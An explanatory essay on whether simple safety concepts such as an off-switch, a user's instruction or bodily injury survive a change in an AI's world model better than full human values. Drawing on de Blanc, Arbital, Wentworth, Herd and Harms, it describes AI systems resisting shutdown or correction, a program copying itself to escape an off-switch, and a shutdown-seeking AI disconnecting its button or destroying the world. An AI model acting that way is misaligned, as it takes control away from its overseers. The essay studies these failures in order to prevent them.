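# Do simple safety concepts survive changes in an AI's world model better than full human values?

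## What happens to a goal when the world model behind it changes

An AI system that plans ahead needs a world model, which is a set of things, properties and relations that it uses to represent its surroundings and predict the effects of its actions. Researchers often call this an *ontology*, a word borrowed from philosophy. The system's builders have to state its goal in the vocabulary of that model, or in something that connects to it. If the system later replaces its world model with a better one, the new vocabulary may contain nothing that matches the old goal. This is one of the older problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend.

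Researchers disagree about which goals would survive a change in the world model. Some expect a few narrow safety concepts, such as an off-switch or a bodily injury, to survive better than full human values because they are tied to events that anyone can observe. Others reply that even an off-switch presupposes agents, causes and lasting objects, all of which a deeper model might describe quite differently. A third group thinks the important question is how much a concept depends on the mind that uses it, rather than how simple it is. All of them start from the same mechanism, which researchers worked out on toy cases.

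### Goals as functions over a model

Most formal work treats a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The agent predicts which states each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected utility. These are states as the agent's world model represents them. A chess program's model contains a board, the pieces and the legal moves, and its goal is to reach positions in which the opponent is in checkmate. The model doesn't represent a bored opponent or a stopped clock, so the goal assigns them no value.

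De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what goes wrong when an agent's world model changes. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state of its old model, O₀. Once the agent relies on a new model, O₁, it predicts states of O₁, for which U is not defined.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, so the goal is a function of how atoms move. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. In a quantum model, atoms are neither basic nor sharply bounded, and the model may not include them at all. The agent can now predict what will happen in the region more accurately, but it can no longer work out how well any predicted outcome meets its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The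 agent's goal is not well defined in the new model, and the agent has to repair that before it can plan.

A physicist would have no trouble here, since quantum statistical mechanics has its own definition of temperature. But the agent lacks the step from the old definition to the new one. Neither its utility function nor better predictions provide that step. Finding what the terms of an old goal should refer to in the new model is called rebinding.

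A goal can refer to something that has no counterpart in the new world model. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later reaches a complete scientific account of human beings and learns that there are no souls. Temperature has a successor in the better theory, but the soul, in this story, has none, so the AI cannot find a new referent for its goal by looking harder. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, sets such "warrantless" goals apart, using the example of a search for a sister who does not exist. The thesis also separates changes of detail, where the new model describes the same environment more or less finely, from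 changes of context, where the level of detail stays the same but the setting alters what a category ought to cover. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. Most of the argument about safety concepts concerns changes of detail.

People go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that came from that view of life. Pärnpuu adds that she may decide helping the poor is still worth doing and base it on common decency instead of the Bible. People manage this partly because they hold most of their goals for several reasons. Someone who avoids stealing out of honesty, fear of the law and the memory of a burglary can lose one of those reasons and still not steal. A single utility function defined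 over a single model has no such backup reasons.

De Blanc proposed a repair. He looks for a function φ that translates each state s of the new model into a state of the old one, then applies the old utility function U, so the new utility is U(φ(s)). The translation can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to a good old state (utility 1) with probability 0.7 and to a bad one (utility 0) with probability 0.3, it scores 0.7. He chooses φ together with a translation in the other direction, picking the pair that lets each model most closely reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and about sensor readings. The method uses only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. It gave the intuitive answer when he tried it on a toy corridor, but he described it as ad hoc, limited to one class of models with finitely many states, and said it would take too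 much computation for large ones. He also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal on sensor readings alone, but rejected this because builders care about what happens in the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that.

A goal can also fail because nothing in the agent's world model ever matched it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose designers describe the objects they care about before the agent has learned any model. The agent then searches what it has learned for structures that fit the description. If it finds none, it either fails or keeps searching.

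### The diamond maximizer

The best-known version of the problem uses a goal that seems hard to get wrong. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the problem of writing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given far more computing power than anyone could build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms (nuclei with six protons) covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score also counts how long they stay that way. Its simplicity means critics can't blame a failure on the complexity of human values. A simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, runs on a computer separate from the physical world and meets no other agents like itself. This removes puzzles about self-reference, and Yudkowsky thinks the remaining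 difficulty is mostly in connecting the goal to the world model.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky set up to explain alignment research, goes through the attempt in stages. It starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory input and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI predicts very well, but each program is a black box. Even if one contains a model of the world accurate to the atom, there is no general rule for finding and counting the diamonds in it.

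So the article restricts the agent to models that its builders can understand. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They build a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Carbon is a primitive in these simulations, a basic kind of object with no parts, labeled 6 in the code. The utility function counts objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four other objects of type 6. The agent can apply this function directly to any future it simulates, and it picks the action with the highest expected amount of diamond. The scheme also needs a rule that connects each simulated universe to the agent's webcam, which the article assumes is available.

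Then the agent runs in the real universe, and experiments show that atoms have nuclei. The common-sense response is to conclude that a carbon atom "really" is a nucleus with six protons, change the goal to count those, and continue making diamond. Arbital calls this step the utility rebinding problem and says that no one has a candidate formula for it. This is slightly overstated, since de Blanc had proposed a method for small models, but his method does not extend to a universe of quantum fields.

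AIXI-atomic cannot take the step anyway, because every hypothesis it can consider consists of classical atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation for the nuclear evidence is that somewhere an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then acts to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. Arbital does not claim to know what behaviour would follow, but it would not be a sensible way to manufacture diamonds, because on this hypothesis the diamonds humans know are only part of the simulation.

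A small calculation shows why the failure is so complete. Take an agent that can represent nuclear physics but whose goal still counts only primitive carbon. Let ε be the probability it leaves for universes in which primitive carbon exists. In all the other universes the count of primitive carbon is zero whatever the agent does, so they contribute some constant c. The expected utility of an action a is then

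(1 − ε) · c + ε · D(a)

where D(a) is the diamond the agent expects from a in the universes with primitive carbon. The first term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. The agent ranks its actions by D(a) alone, and it does so whether ε is one in ten or one in a billion. Arbital expresses this by saying that a probability of zero for universes made of quarks and a constant utility on all of them produce identical behaviour, and that AIXI-atomic in effect cares only about diamonds of fundamental carbon. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, reaches the same result with a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. Its programmers hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the first world model, the system moves on to protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no carbon. The system is then indifferent among all outcomes under its main hypothesis,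 and the tiny remaining probabilities decide what it does.

On this analysis, an agent with a broken goal keeps planning with its full capability rather than stopping. It plans for worlds that almost certainly do not exist, and real people and resources matter to it only as means to its goal.

Even a successful rebinding involves a choice. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons, and the goal must either include carbon-14 or exclude it. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but a programmer who knew only whole atoms would have had no reason to write that clause. Arbital compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are people, since they have some parts of a human mind and not others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts also decides whether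 chimpanzees count, even if they don't intend to.

A comment on the Arbital article disputes how widely the diamond example applies. It argues that the problem is an artefact of the example, because diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write the description directly in the model's primitives, an approach everyone already agrees is a dead end. The comment says a realistic system would learn what a word such as "programmer" means from its perceptions, and could use the same learning process to work out what the word refers to after its model of physics changes. Six months later the commenter still thought the concern was serious, and reported that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had arrived at it independently.

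The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic, whose designers ruled out the true hypothesis in advance. The story shows that a precise definition doesn't protect a goal if it refers to parts of a model that the next model discards, but not that a learned concept would break in the same way. Soares thought relearning, in which the system reinterprets its old training examples each time its model improves, was promising but needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. The commenter also conceded that it is hard to get agents to care about things in the world at all.

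### Why the problem arrives before new physics

A real system has limited computing power, so it does not represent an aeroplane atom by atom. According to Arbital, it would have a multi-level map that uses wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. The goal refers to some part of this map, and the system can redraw that part without learning any new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. According to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before an AI overturns physics.

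Suppose a warehouse robot's first model contains a list of objects, each with a label such as "person". Its goal includes a penalty for hitting anything labelled "person". After more training, the robot predicts movement better with a map of which patches of floor will be occupied in the next few seconds, and it stops using the list. The penalty still refers to the list, which the robot no longer keeps up to date, even though no one has discovered anything new about people.

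Results on capable agents support the same conclusion but don't prove it. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that any agent able to generalize to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. But a model can become more accurate by improving its numerical estimates while keeping the same categories. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem for many years, goes further in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He suggests that an increase in capability can itself be seen as a change, and presumably an improvement, in the world model.

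In 2016 Pärnpuu could still say that the problem did not matter in practice, because programmers either designed the representation themselves or kept control of the parameters and tested the result. Today's large neural networks form their representations in training, without a programmer specifying them. Experiments would have to show whether these representations shift enough to detach a goal, since the arguments above do not settle the question.

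### Modest concepts and full human values

The dispute compares three narrow concepts with one very broad target. The narrow ones are here called modest concepts.

A safety goal can be to leave an off-switch working, follow a user's instruction, or avoid causing physical injury. An off-switch is a control that halts the system, such as a red button that cuts power to a robot's motors. A user's instruction is something a person tells the system to do or not to do, such as a typed request to leave the files in one folder alone. A physical injury is damage to a person's body, such as a wrist that a robot arm breaks.

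Full human values, as a target for an AI, means everything people care about, including what they would care about after reflection. When a family decides whether an elderly father should leave his house, his safety matters, but so do his independence, the friends on his street, his daughter's exhaustion, and what he would say about the decision a year later. No single event would show whether the family made the right decision.

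An observable is something that sensors or people register directly, such as the position of a button or the words of a spoken sentence. A latent variable is something a world model infers from observables, such as a person's intention or an atom's nucleus. Each modest concept is closely tied to an observable event, unlike most of what people value.

Soares relies on the thesis that human values are complex, meaning no simple seed generates them all, and fragile, meaning a mistake along one dimension could destroy nearly all the value. If that is right, a rebinding that preserves 90% of human values might be almost worthless, while one that recovers most off-switches would still be of some use. But Soares also argues that a superintelligent system needs detailed knowledge of what people value to carry out even simple tasks safely. A simple safety concept could therefore survive every change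 of world model and still not be enough to make the system safe.

### Having a concept, aiming at it, and acting against it

Arguments about AI and human concepts often conflate several questions that have separate answers. Suppose the system in the earlier off-switch example has just adopted a new world model.

An AI with a new world model might lack the concept of being switched off, because nothing in the model, at any level, groups together the events that people would describe that way. Or it might have the concept while its goals refer to something else. The new model correctly predicts what happens when somebody presses the off button, but the clause in the goal meant to protect the button still refers to an entry in the discarded model. Or its goals might refer to the concept correctly, and the AI might still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish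 its other work.

An AI can have a concept without its goals being tied to that concept. Soares observes that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and feel no obligation to give up contraceptives, and Tegmark uses the same example. In the same way, an AI could work out what its builders meant without acquiring the goal of doing it. Evidence that an advanced AI would understand off-switches or human values therefore shows only that it would have those concepts. A good deal of optimism about AI rests on evidence of this kind.

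*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarizes the central thesis of the literature on AI incentives, that some intermediate aims, including keeping one's present goal intact, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Soares points out that a system that ranks outcomes by its present goal may thus have reason to remove the mechanism its builders would use to correct it. Research on corrigibility looks for ways to avoid this problem. A corrigible AI is disposed to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by its principal, the person or group whose instructions it should follow. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, constructs goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent updates to them.

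Removing an agent's incentive to resist correction would leave the other difficulties in place. An agent with no wish to resist its off-switch may still disable it by accident if "off-switch" no longer refers to anything in its model. The incentive to resist correction also arises for almost any final goal, so it gives little help in choosing between a modest goal and an ambitious one. The comparison of modest concepts with full human values depends on whether the new model still contains the concept (possession) and whether the goal still refers to it (binding).

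## The case that off-switches, instructions and injuries are anchored in observable events

No one has published the whole argument that off-switches, instructions and injuries will survive a change of world model better than full human values. Its parts come from several writers, most of whom were working on other problems. One wrote about what kinds of things people value, and others argued that a narrow goal is easier to specify than a broad one. The oldest part is a small calculation by de Blanc, which doesn't mention off-switches.

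The argument is that rebinding a goal to a new world model is easier if something outside both the old and new models connects them, as sensor readings can. A microphone delivers the same signal whether the system represents the room as atoms or as quantum fields. So if a goal mentions an event with a distinctive reading, such as a button press, the system can use the reading to find that event again. It would need some other way to find somebody's happiness. A narrow goal also leaves the system fewer terms to find.

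### Most of what people value has no reading of its own

The first part comes from alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a mass killing is happening in a country the news ignores. She doesn't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In other worlds, the mass graves appear in news photographs, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she objects to news coverage of mass graves rather than to the killings.

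Wentworth considers an idealized person who has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her utility is a function of the variables in her model, and nearly all of them are latent, such as trees, cars and other people's moods. She infers these from what she sees and hears, but the evidence never fully settles them. A smile and a grimace can look alike in a photograph, for example. How she ranks possible worlds depends on her estimates of them, but she cares about the worlds themselves. Her utility can even depend on the happiness of people she will never meet or think about.

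This makes it hard for an AI to help her. If it plans with her world model, it inherits her mistakes about what will happen. If it plans with its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables her utility function depends on. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say what, if anything, her variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

Even in hindsight, you can't always tell whether you got what you wanted. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician takes the plaque off at the last minute, your name never leaves the solar system, and you may never find out.

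An off-switch seems very different. Pressing the button closes a contact and changes the voltage on a wire, and both the system and a bystander can detect that something happened. Wentworth's article doesn't discuss off-switches, so this comparison is an inference from his argument.

By his standard, the button is a latent variable too, since he counts even rocks and cars among the things people infer from raw sense data. So the argument can't rest on a sharp line between what people observe and what they infer. It needs the weaker premise that sensor readings leave almost no doubt about some inferred things. Any model that predicts the voltage on the button's wire must represent "pressed" and "not pressed" differently, but a model could predict what a lonely man says and does on camera without containing any single variable that matches what the man means by loneliness.

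Off-switches, instructions and injuries are not equally well anchored in observable events. A typed instruction is the best anchored, because its text is an input to the system and every later world model has to account for those exact characters. A button press is almost as well anchored. Injury is the least well anchored, since a broken wrist shows up on an X-ray but a concussion may show nothing for hours, and no instrument can measure whether a bruise is bad enough to count.

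Wentworth thinks some latent variables can carry over between world models too. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the next, so he thinks an alien, or an AI with a radically different world model, could recognize the pattern. A ghost probably has no counterpart in such a model. The pointers problem therefore makes modest concepts more likely to survive a change in world model than the other things people value, but only by degree, and the difference is larger for loneliness than for trees.

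A reader's review below *The Pointers Problem* compares it with de Blanc's ontological crisis and sketches a formal answer. The user's values are a reward function r on the states of one fixed, loosely specified model. Each more detailed hypothesis about the world has an interpretation map ι from its states to those of the fixed model, so the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)). The states differ between hypotheses, but the possible actions and observations are the same. De Blanc's method likewise keeps sensors and movements fixed while everything between them can change, which is why a distinctive sensor reading is so useful in it.

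### The corridor that turned out to be longer

De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it tries to step past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor reads left end, right end or neither, so the second and third squares look the same to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which gives the four squares utilities of (0, 0, 0, 1).

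The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares, and the middle three all give the reading "neither". De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should go to the new right end. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it had thought, but he finds every other answer counterintuitive.

Here the translation φ maps squares in the new model to squares in the old one. De Blanc scores how closely φ and its partner in the other direction reproduce each model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match. At the new right end, the new model predicts the reading "right end" with certainty. If φ matches this square to the old right end with probability q and to other squares otherwise, the old model predicts "right end" with probability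 q after translation, and the penalty is ln(1/q). The penalty is 0 when q is 1, about 0.69 when q is one half, and grows without limit as q approaches 0, so the shared reading favors matching the two right ends.

The sensor reading doesn't help φ match the middle square of the new corridor to an old square. The predicted reading is "neither" for both the old second and third squares, so either match has zero penalty. Only the movements can distinguish them, and they imply different matches depending on the direction of travel. In the old corridor, a step right from the second square leads to the third, so an agent that enters the middle square from the left should match it to the old third square. A step left from the third leads to the second, so an agent that enters from the right should match it to the old second square.

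De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps any change that improves the score. The search can get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and his program found several of these. The map he published is the best of ten runs. Each column gives the probabilities that a new square corresponds to each of the old ones:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
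|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a goal is translated, each new square's utility is the sum of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in that square's column. For the goal "stand at the right end", only the bottom row counts, and the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal carries over exactly.

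Suppose the agent's goal is instead "stand in the third square", with old utilities (0, 0, 1, 0). De Blanc didn't work through this case, so we calculated it with his published map. Only the third row of the map counts, and the new utilities are (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent will go to the fourth square and would consider the middle square about half as good. The fourth square is correct if the builders wanted the agent next to the right end, but it is one square too far if they wanted the agent at a cupboard three squares from the left. Under the old model those were the same instruction, so the goal didn't specify which one they meant.

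Translating a square into the new model and back shows the same contrast. The old right end comes back as itself with probability 1, while the old third square does so with probability 0.856 and otherwise usually comes back as the second square.

The second goal still did better than one might expect. The third square has no reading of its own, but it is one step from a square that does, and the map found it through that connection. A hidden thing can therefore be anchored through an observable neighbour, though in this corridor the effect holds for one step and is about half gone after two. Many things that people value may be connected to observable things in a similar way, which would reduce the modest concepts' advantage.

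The example also favors anchors because the method assumes that the agent's sensors and movements never change. De Blanc left open what to do when someone replaces them. Systems will often gain new sensors as they become more capable. If engineers replaced the corridor agent's end-detector with a camera, the agent would no longer receive the reading "right end", and someone would have to establish which camera images correspond to it before the method could start. The agent also has no way to tamper with its sensor in this example, so it can't get the reading without being at the end.

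### Fewer terms to find again

The second part of the argument is about the number of terms in a goal. Nobody seems to have worked out this argument for changes of world model, but it follows easily from Soares's premise that human values are complex and fragile.

Suppose a system finds the right new referent for any one term with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An off-switch goal might have three terms: the button, the press, and the system's halting. The system gets all three right with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. With a hundred terms, the probability falls to about 37%, and with a thousand, to about one in 23,000. No one knows how many terms human values would need, but a thousand doesn't seem too many to cover everything people care about.

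That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which is probably false. A method that finds the right referent for "friend" will probably find the right one for "neighbour" too, and a bad method will fail on many terms together. The more correlated the errors are, the less the number of terms matters. A large set of connected concepts may also contain clues about a missing one, as the right end of the corridor did for the square beside it.

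For injury, the argument can be made without probabilities. People care about not being injured, so any system that correctly rebinds everything people care about has also rebound "injury". Rebinding "injury" therefore can't be harder than rebinding full human values, and a system could do it while losing many other values. This reasoning doesn't extend as easily to off-switches, which few people value for their own sake, or to the question of whose instructions an AI should follow.

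### Easier to specify in the first place

The remaining support comes from writers who argue that a modest goal is easier to specify at the start. They focus mostly on building a system, and much less on what happens when it replaces its world model. Their arguments are still relevant because rebinding a goal means specifying it again in a new vocabulary. If the goal was short and clear the first time, there is some reason to expect that it will be the second time too.

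Goldstein and Robinson argue for the narrowest of these goals in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its builders put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI has done useful work. Goldstein and Robinson divide the specification problem into two steps. The builders must articulate a safe goal, then encode it in a reward function, the rule that scores the AI's behaviour in training. They think human flourishing is already difficult at the first step, because people find their deepest goals hard to put into words. Shutdown is easier to define. For example, it could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold, which the AI could check if it monitors its own resources. For the second step, they suggest putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the AI a large reward each time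 it presses the button.

They also make a point about shutdown that supports the case for anchors, though they make it for a different purpose. An AI can wrongly believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but it arguably can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because it would have to be running to believe anything. Descartes used the same reasoning to prove his own existence. If "shutdown" means that the agent no longer exists, any agent that is still reasoning can be sure it hasn't happened, whatever world model it uses. Few other goals can be checked in a way that depends so little on the agent's theories.

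Goldstein and Robinson also give reasons for caution. An AI trained to press its shutdown button may come to care about pressing the button and not about the shutdown, which would give it an incentive to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. They add in a footnote that a shutdown-seeking AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every part of it was off. The threshold on computing power has the same gap, because someone has to specify whose computing power counts. Their proposal is also about an AI that seeks shutdown, and such an AI might even resist losing that goal. The proposal supports the claim that "shutdown" is easy to define, but it is not evidence that an AI with other goals would leave its off-switch alone.

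Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, makes the argument for instructions in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means systems that pursue explicit goals and direct their own learning. He expects developers to build the first ones to do what they are told, and he thinks this is the better choice. It avoids having to specify human values in an "adequately precise and stable way". Such a system needs to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but it doesn't need a theory of what is good for its user. Herd estimated that the language models of 2024 already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. Developers could also still correct the system with further instructions.

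Herd comes closer than the others to the subject of changing world models when he uses the word "stable". He worries that a system that keeps learning will come to understand its goals differently over time. But he concedes that following instructions is in one respect more complicated than a fixed goal such as making paperclips, because what a person will ask for next depends on how the world changes in the meantime.

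Observable anchors help Herd's proposal less than they first seem to. The words of an instruction are easy to observe, but he wants an AI that does what its user means and checks before acting on a guess. He describes a bad assistant who hears that the boss needs some rest and cancels all the day's appointments. The assistant heard the words correctly but missed the boss's intention, which is a latent variable like the ones in Wentworth's article. An anchor would let an AI with a new world model recover the words of an instruction, but the AI would still have to work out their meaning.

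A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd wrote that the approach was more likely to be tried and harder to carry out than he had thought, though still probably easier than aligning an AI with human values. One reason is that the AI has to decide who its principal is when the principal is missing or dead, when members of a group give conflicting orders, or when someone impersonates the principal. Even a perfect recording of a command doesn't establish that the speaker had the authority to give it. Another reason is that a system that works out for itself what its goals mean and remembers the answers has in effect changed those goals. Herd expects the outcome to be harder to predict if training has also given the system other goals, such as refusing harmful requests. This kind of reinterpretation could happen gradually, without any dramatic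 change in the AI's understanding of physics.

Herd also suggests a fix for an AI that guards its latest instruction against interruption. The developers would give it a ranked list of standing instructions: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admits this looks like a clumsy hack. It also makes the goal more complex, when its appeal was its simplicity.

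Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and to have no other top-level goal. Harms thinks that one "fairly simple, universal concept" produces behaviours that had often looked separate, such as obeying, avoiding drastic side effects and accepting shutdown. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a corrigible agent as one that regards itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws. The paper contrasts this with human values, which are tacit, depend on context and keep changing.

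If Harms is right that the concept is universal, then minds very unlike ours could share it, and it might reappear in a new world model even if no observable reading marked it. That would protect it in a different way from an anchor in observable events. In one example that Potham and Harms use to teach the concept to a model, an agent sees that a refrigerator door is open. If it closes the door and the principal wanted it open, she can reopen it later. If it leaves the door open and that was a mistake, the food spoils and she can't undo it. So the agent closes the door and tells her. The door's position is a single observable reading, but the decision depends on what the principal could still correct afterwards, which the agent must judge using its whole model of her situation.

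Harms has since withdrawn part of his case. His mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically", according to a note added to *CAST*. In November 2025 he published a critique of his own work in which he also questioned his claim that developers could correct an almost-corrigible AI, though he doesn't think the critique invalidates everything. The concept may still be simple for people to grasp, but an AI that has to find it again in a new world model needs more than a human reader's intuition. The failure of the formal measure is some evidence that corrigibility is harder to state than to understand. In *AI Corrigibility Debate: Max Harms vs. Jeremy Gillen*, held the same month, Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, disputed that corrigibility is the easier problem.

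Potham and Harms come closest to stating the whole claim as a testable hypothesis. They propose that corrigibility's conceptual simplicity makes it robust as capabilities grow, and they plan to train models of 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters to be corrigible and see whether the behaviour holds. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results. The plan compares model sizes, so it would bear on changes of world model only if the larger models represent people and their instructions differently from the smaller ones, which someone would have to measure separately.

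## The objection that these concepts presuppose agents, causation and persistence

An off-switch is meant to make an AI stop when the right person tells it to. A voltage on a wire can represent that instruction, but only under conditions that involve agents, causes and objects that last through time. The voltage can stay the same through any change of world model, but a deeper model might describe agents, causation and persistence quite differently. The system could then identify the voltage in its new model and still have lost the concept of an off-switch.

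Most of the material for this objection comes from philosophers and causal modeling researchers who were not writing about changes in world models, so applying it to safety rules goes beyond what they argued.

### What each concept takes for granted

When a technician presses the red button on a factory robot and the motors stop, the robot's log shows a closed contact and then a drop in motor current. The log would look the same if a cat had walked across the panel, or if a loose wire had made the press useless and a power cut had happened to stop the motors a second later. Only in the technician's case did somebody entitled to stop the robot actually stop it. The concept of an off-switch also assumes a single system that runs and then stops. If the control program had copied itself to another machine just before the press, the motors would stop but the program would keep running elsewhere.

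An instruction needs a speaker, an addressee, a meaning and a time over which it holds. Suppose a user asks an assistant to leave the files in the accounts folder alone. If the assistant had instead read the same sentence in an email it was summarizing, nobody would have instructed it. It is unclear whether the request covers a second program that the assistant launches to tidy the disk, or whether renaming a file counts as leaving it alone. The user probably didn't say whether the request still holds next month.

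The concept of injury presupposes a bounded body, a cause and a baseline state. A scratch on a wheelchair is not an injury, but a crack in an artificial hip probably is, though both are equipment. A bruise counts against a robot only if the robot caused it. The baseline matters most in medicine. If a robot treats a patient's weakening leg for a month, the leg may end up weaker than it was at the start but stronger than it would have been without treatment. Whether the robot has harmed her depends on which of those two states is the baseline.

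| Concept | Agents | Causation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Someone entitled to press it | The press makes the system stop | One system that was running and then is not |
| User's instruction | A speaker and an addressee | The speaker's choice produced the words | The same speaker and addressee for as long as the instruction holds |
| Physical injury | A person with a bounded body | Something did the damage | The same body before and after |

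The table has no separate column for the meaning of an instruction. That meaning raises the problem of hidden intentions, which Herd's assistant faced when he cancelled the boss's appointments.

### Who counts as an agent

One way to find out whether something is an agent is to experiment on it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

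Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of cheese, and going left gives it 0.30. If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this, the two chances swap and the mouse starts going left.

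A further experiment checks whether the mouse changed its behaviour to get a particular result. The experimenters cut the connection between its choice and everything that follows, including where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to the position of the cheese, its earlier response depended on the consequences, and the method classes the choice as a decision.

People pass this test easily, since an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A thermostat fails it because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps sending the same signals and makes a cold room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent,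 but the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

That is awkward for the modest concepts. If a robot runs a frozen policy, the agent being instructed may turn out to be the robot plus the engineers and computers that trained it, and a switch that stops "the agent" would have to stop the training as well. Some current systems might do better on the test. A language model that is told that two of its tools have swapped functions, and then uses them correctly, seems to adapt in the relevant sense even though its training is over.

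Kenton and colleagues also applied their method to an assistance game, a set-up that alignment researchers proposed in 2016. A human and a robot share one utility function. The human knows her own preferences, and the robot has to infer them from what she does. The method produced a single agent that makes both the human's decisions and the robot's, because it groups decisions by the goals they serve. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it by adding a condition about what each party remembers.

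Suppose, however, that an AI's new world model divided the world into agents in the same way. The human and the robot would then be parts of one agent, and the human's order to stop would be a message from that agent to itself. Corrigibility is a relation between an AI and a principal who can overrule it, so it could not hold within a single agent. This would happen when the AI completely shares its principal's goal, which is what many builders hope to achieve.

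Even when goals differ, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines what a thermometer is like, which in turn affects whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, and if it leaves out the reading, the thermometer is the goal. Kenton and colleagues find all these answers reasonable in context and say that choosing variables is in a sense choosing a frame.

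In a factory, a manager might order a stop and an operator press the button. A model that includes the order may show the manager as the one who decided, while a model without it will show the operator. A robot that has to check whether the person who decided was entitled to would therefore check a different person depending on which model it used.

The same paper includes a model in which a human can override an agent's actions, which is close to an off-switch. In the diagram, the override is a chance variable, meaning it is neither a decision nor a goal. The agent takes the override into account and would generally do worse if it ignored what it knew about it. But the diagram doesn't include the person who does the overriding, so an agent can evidently plan around being overridden without representing anyone who overrides it.

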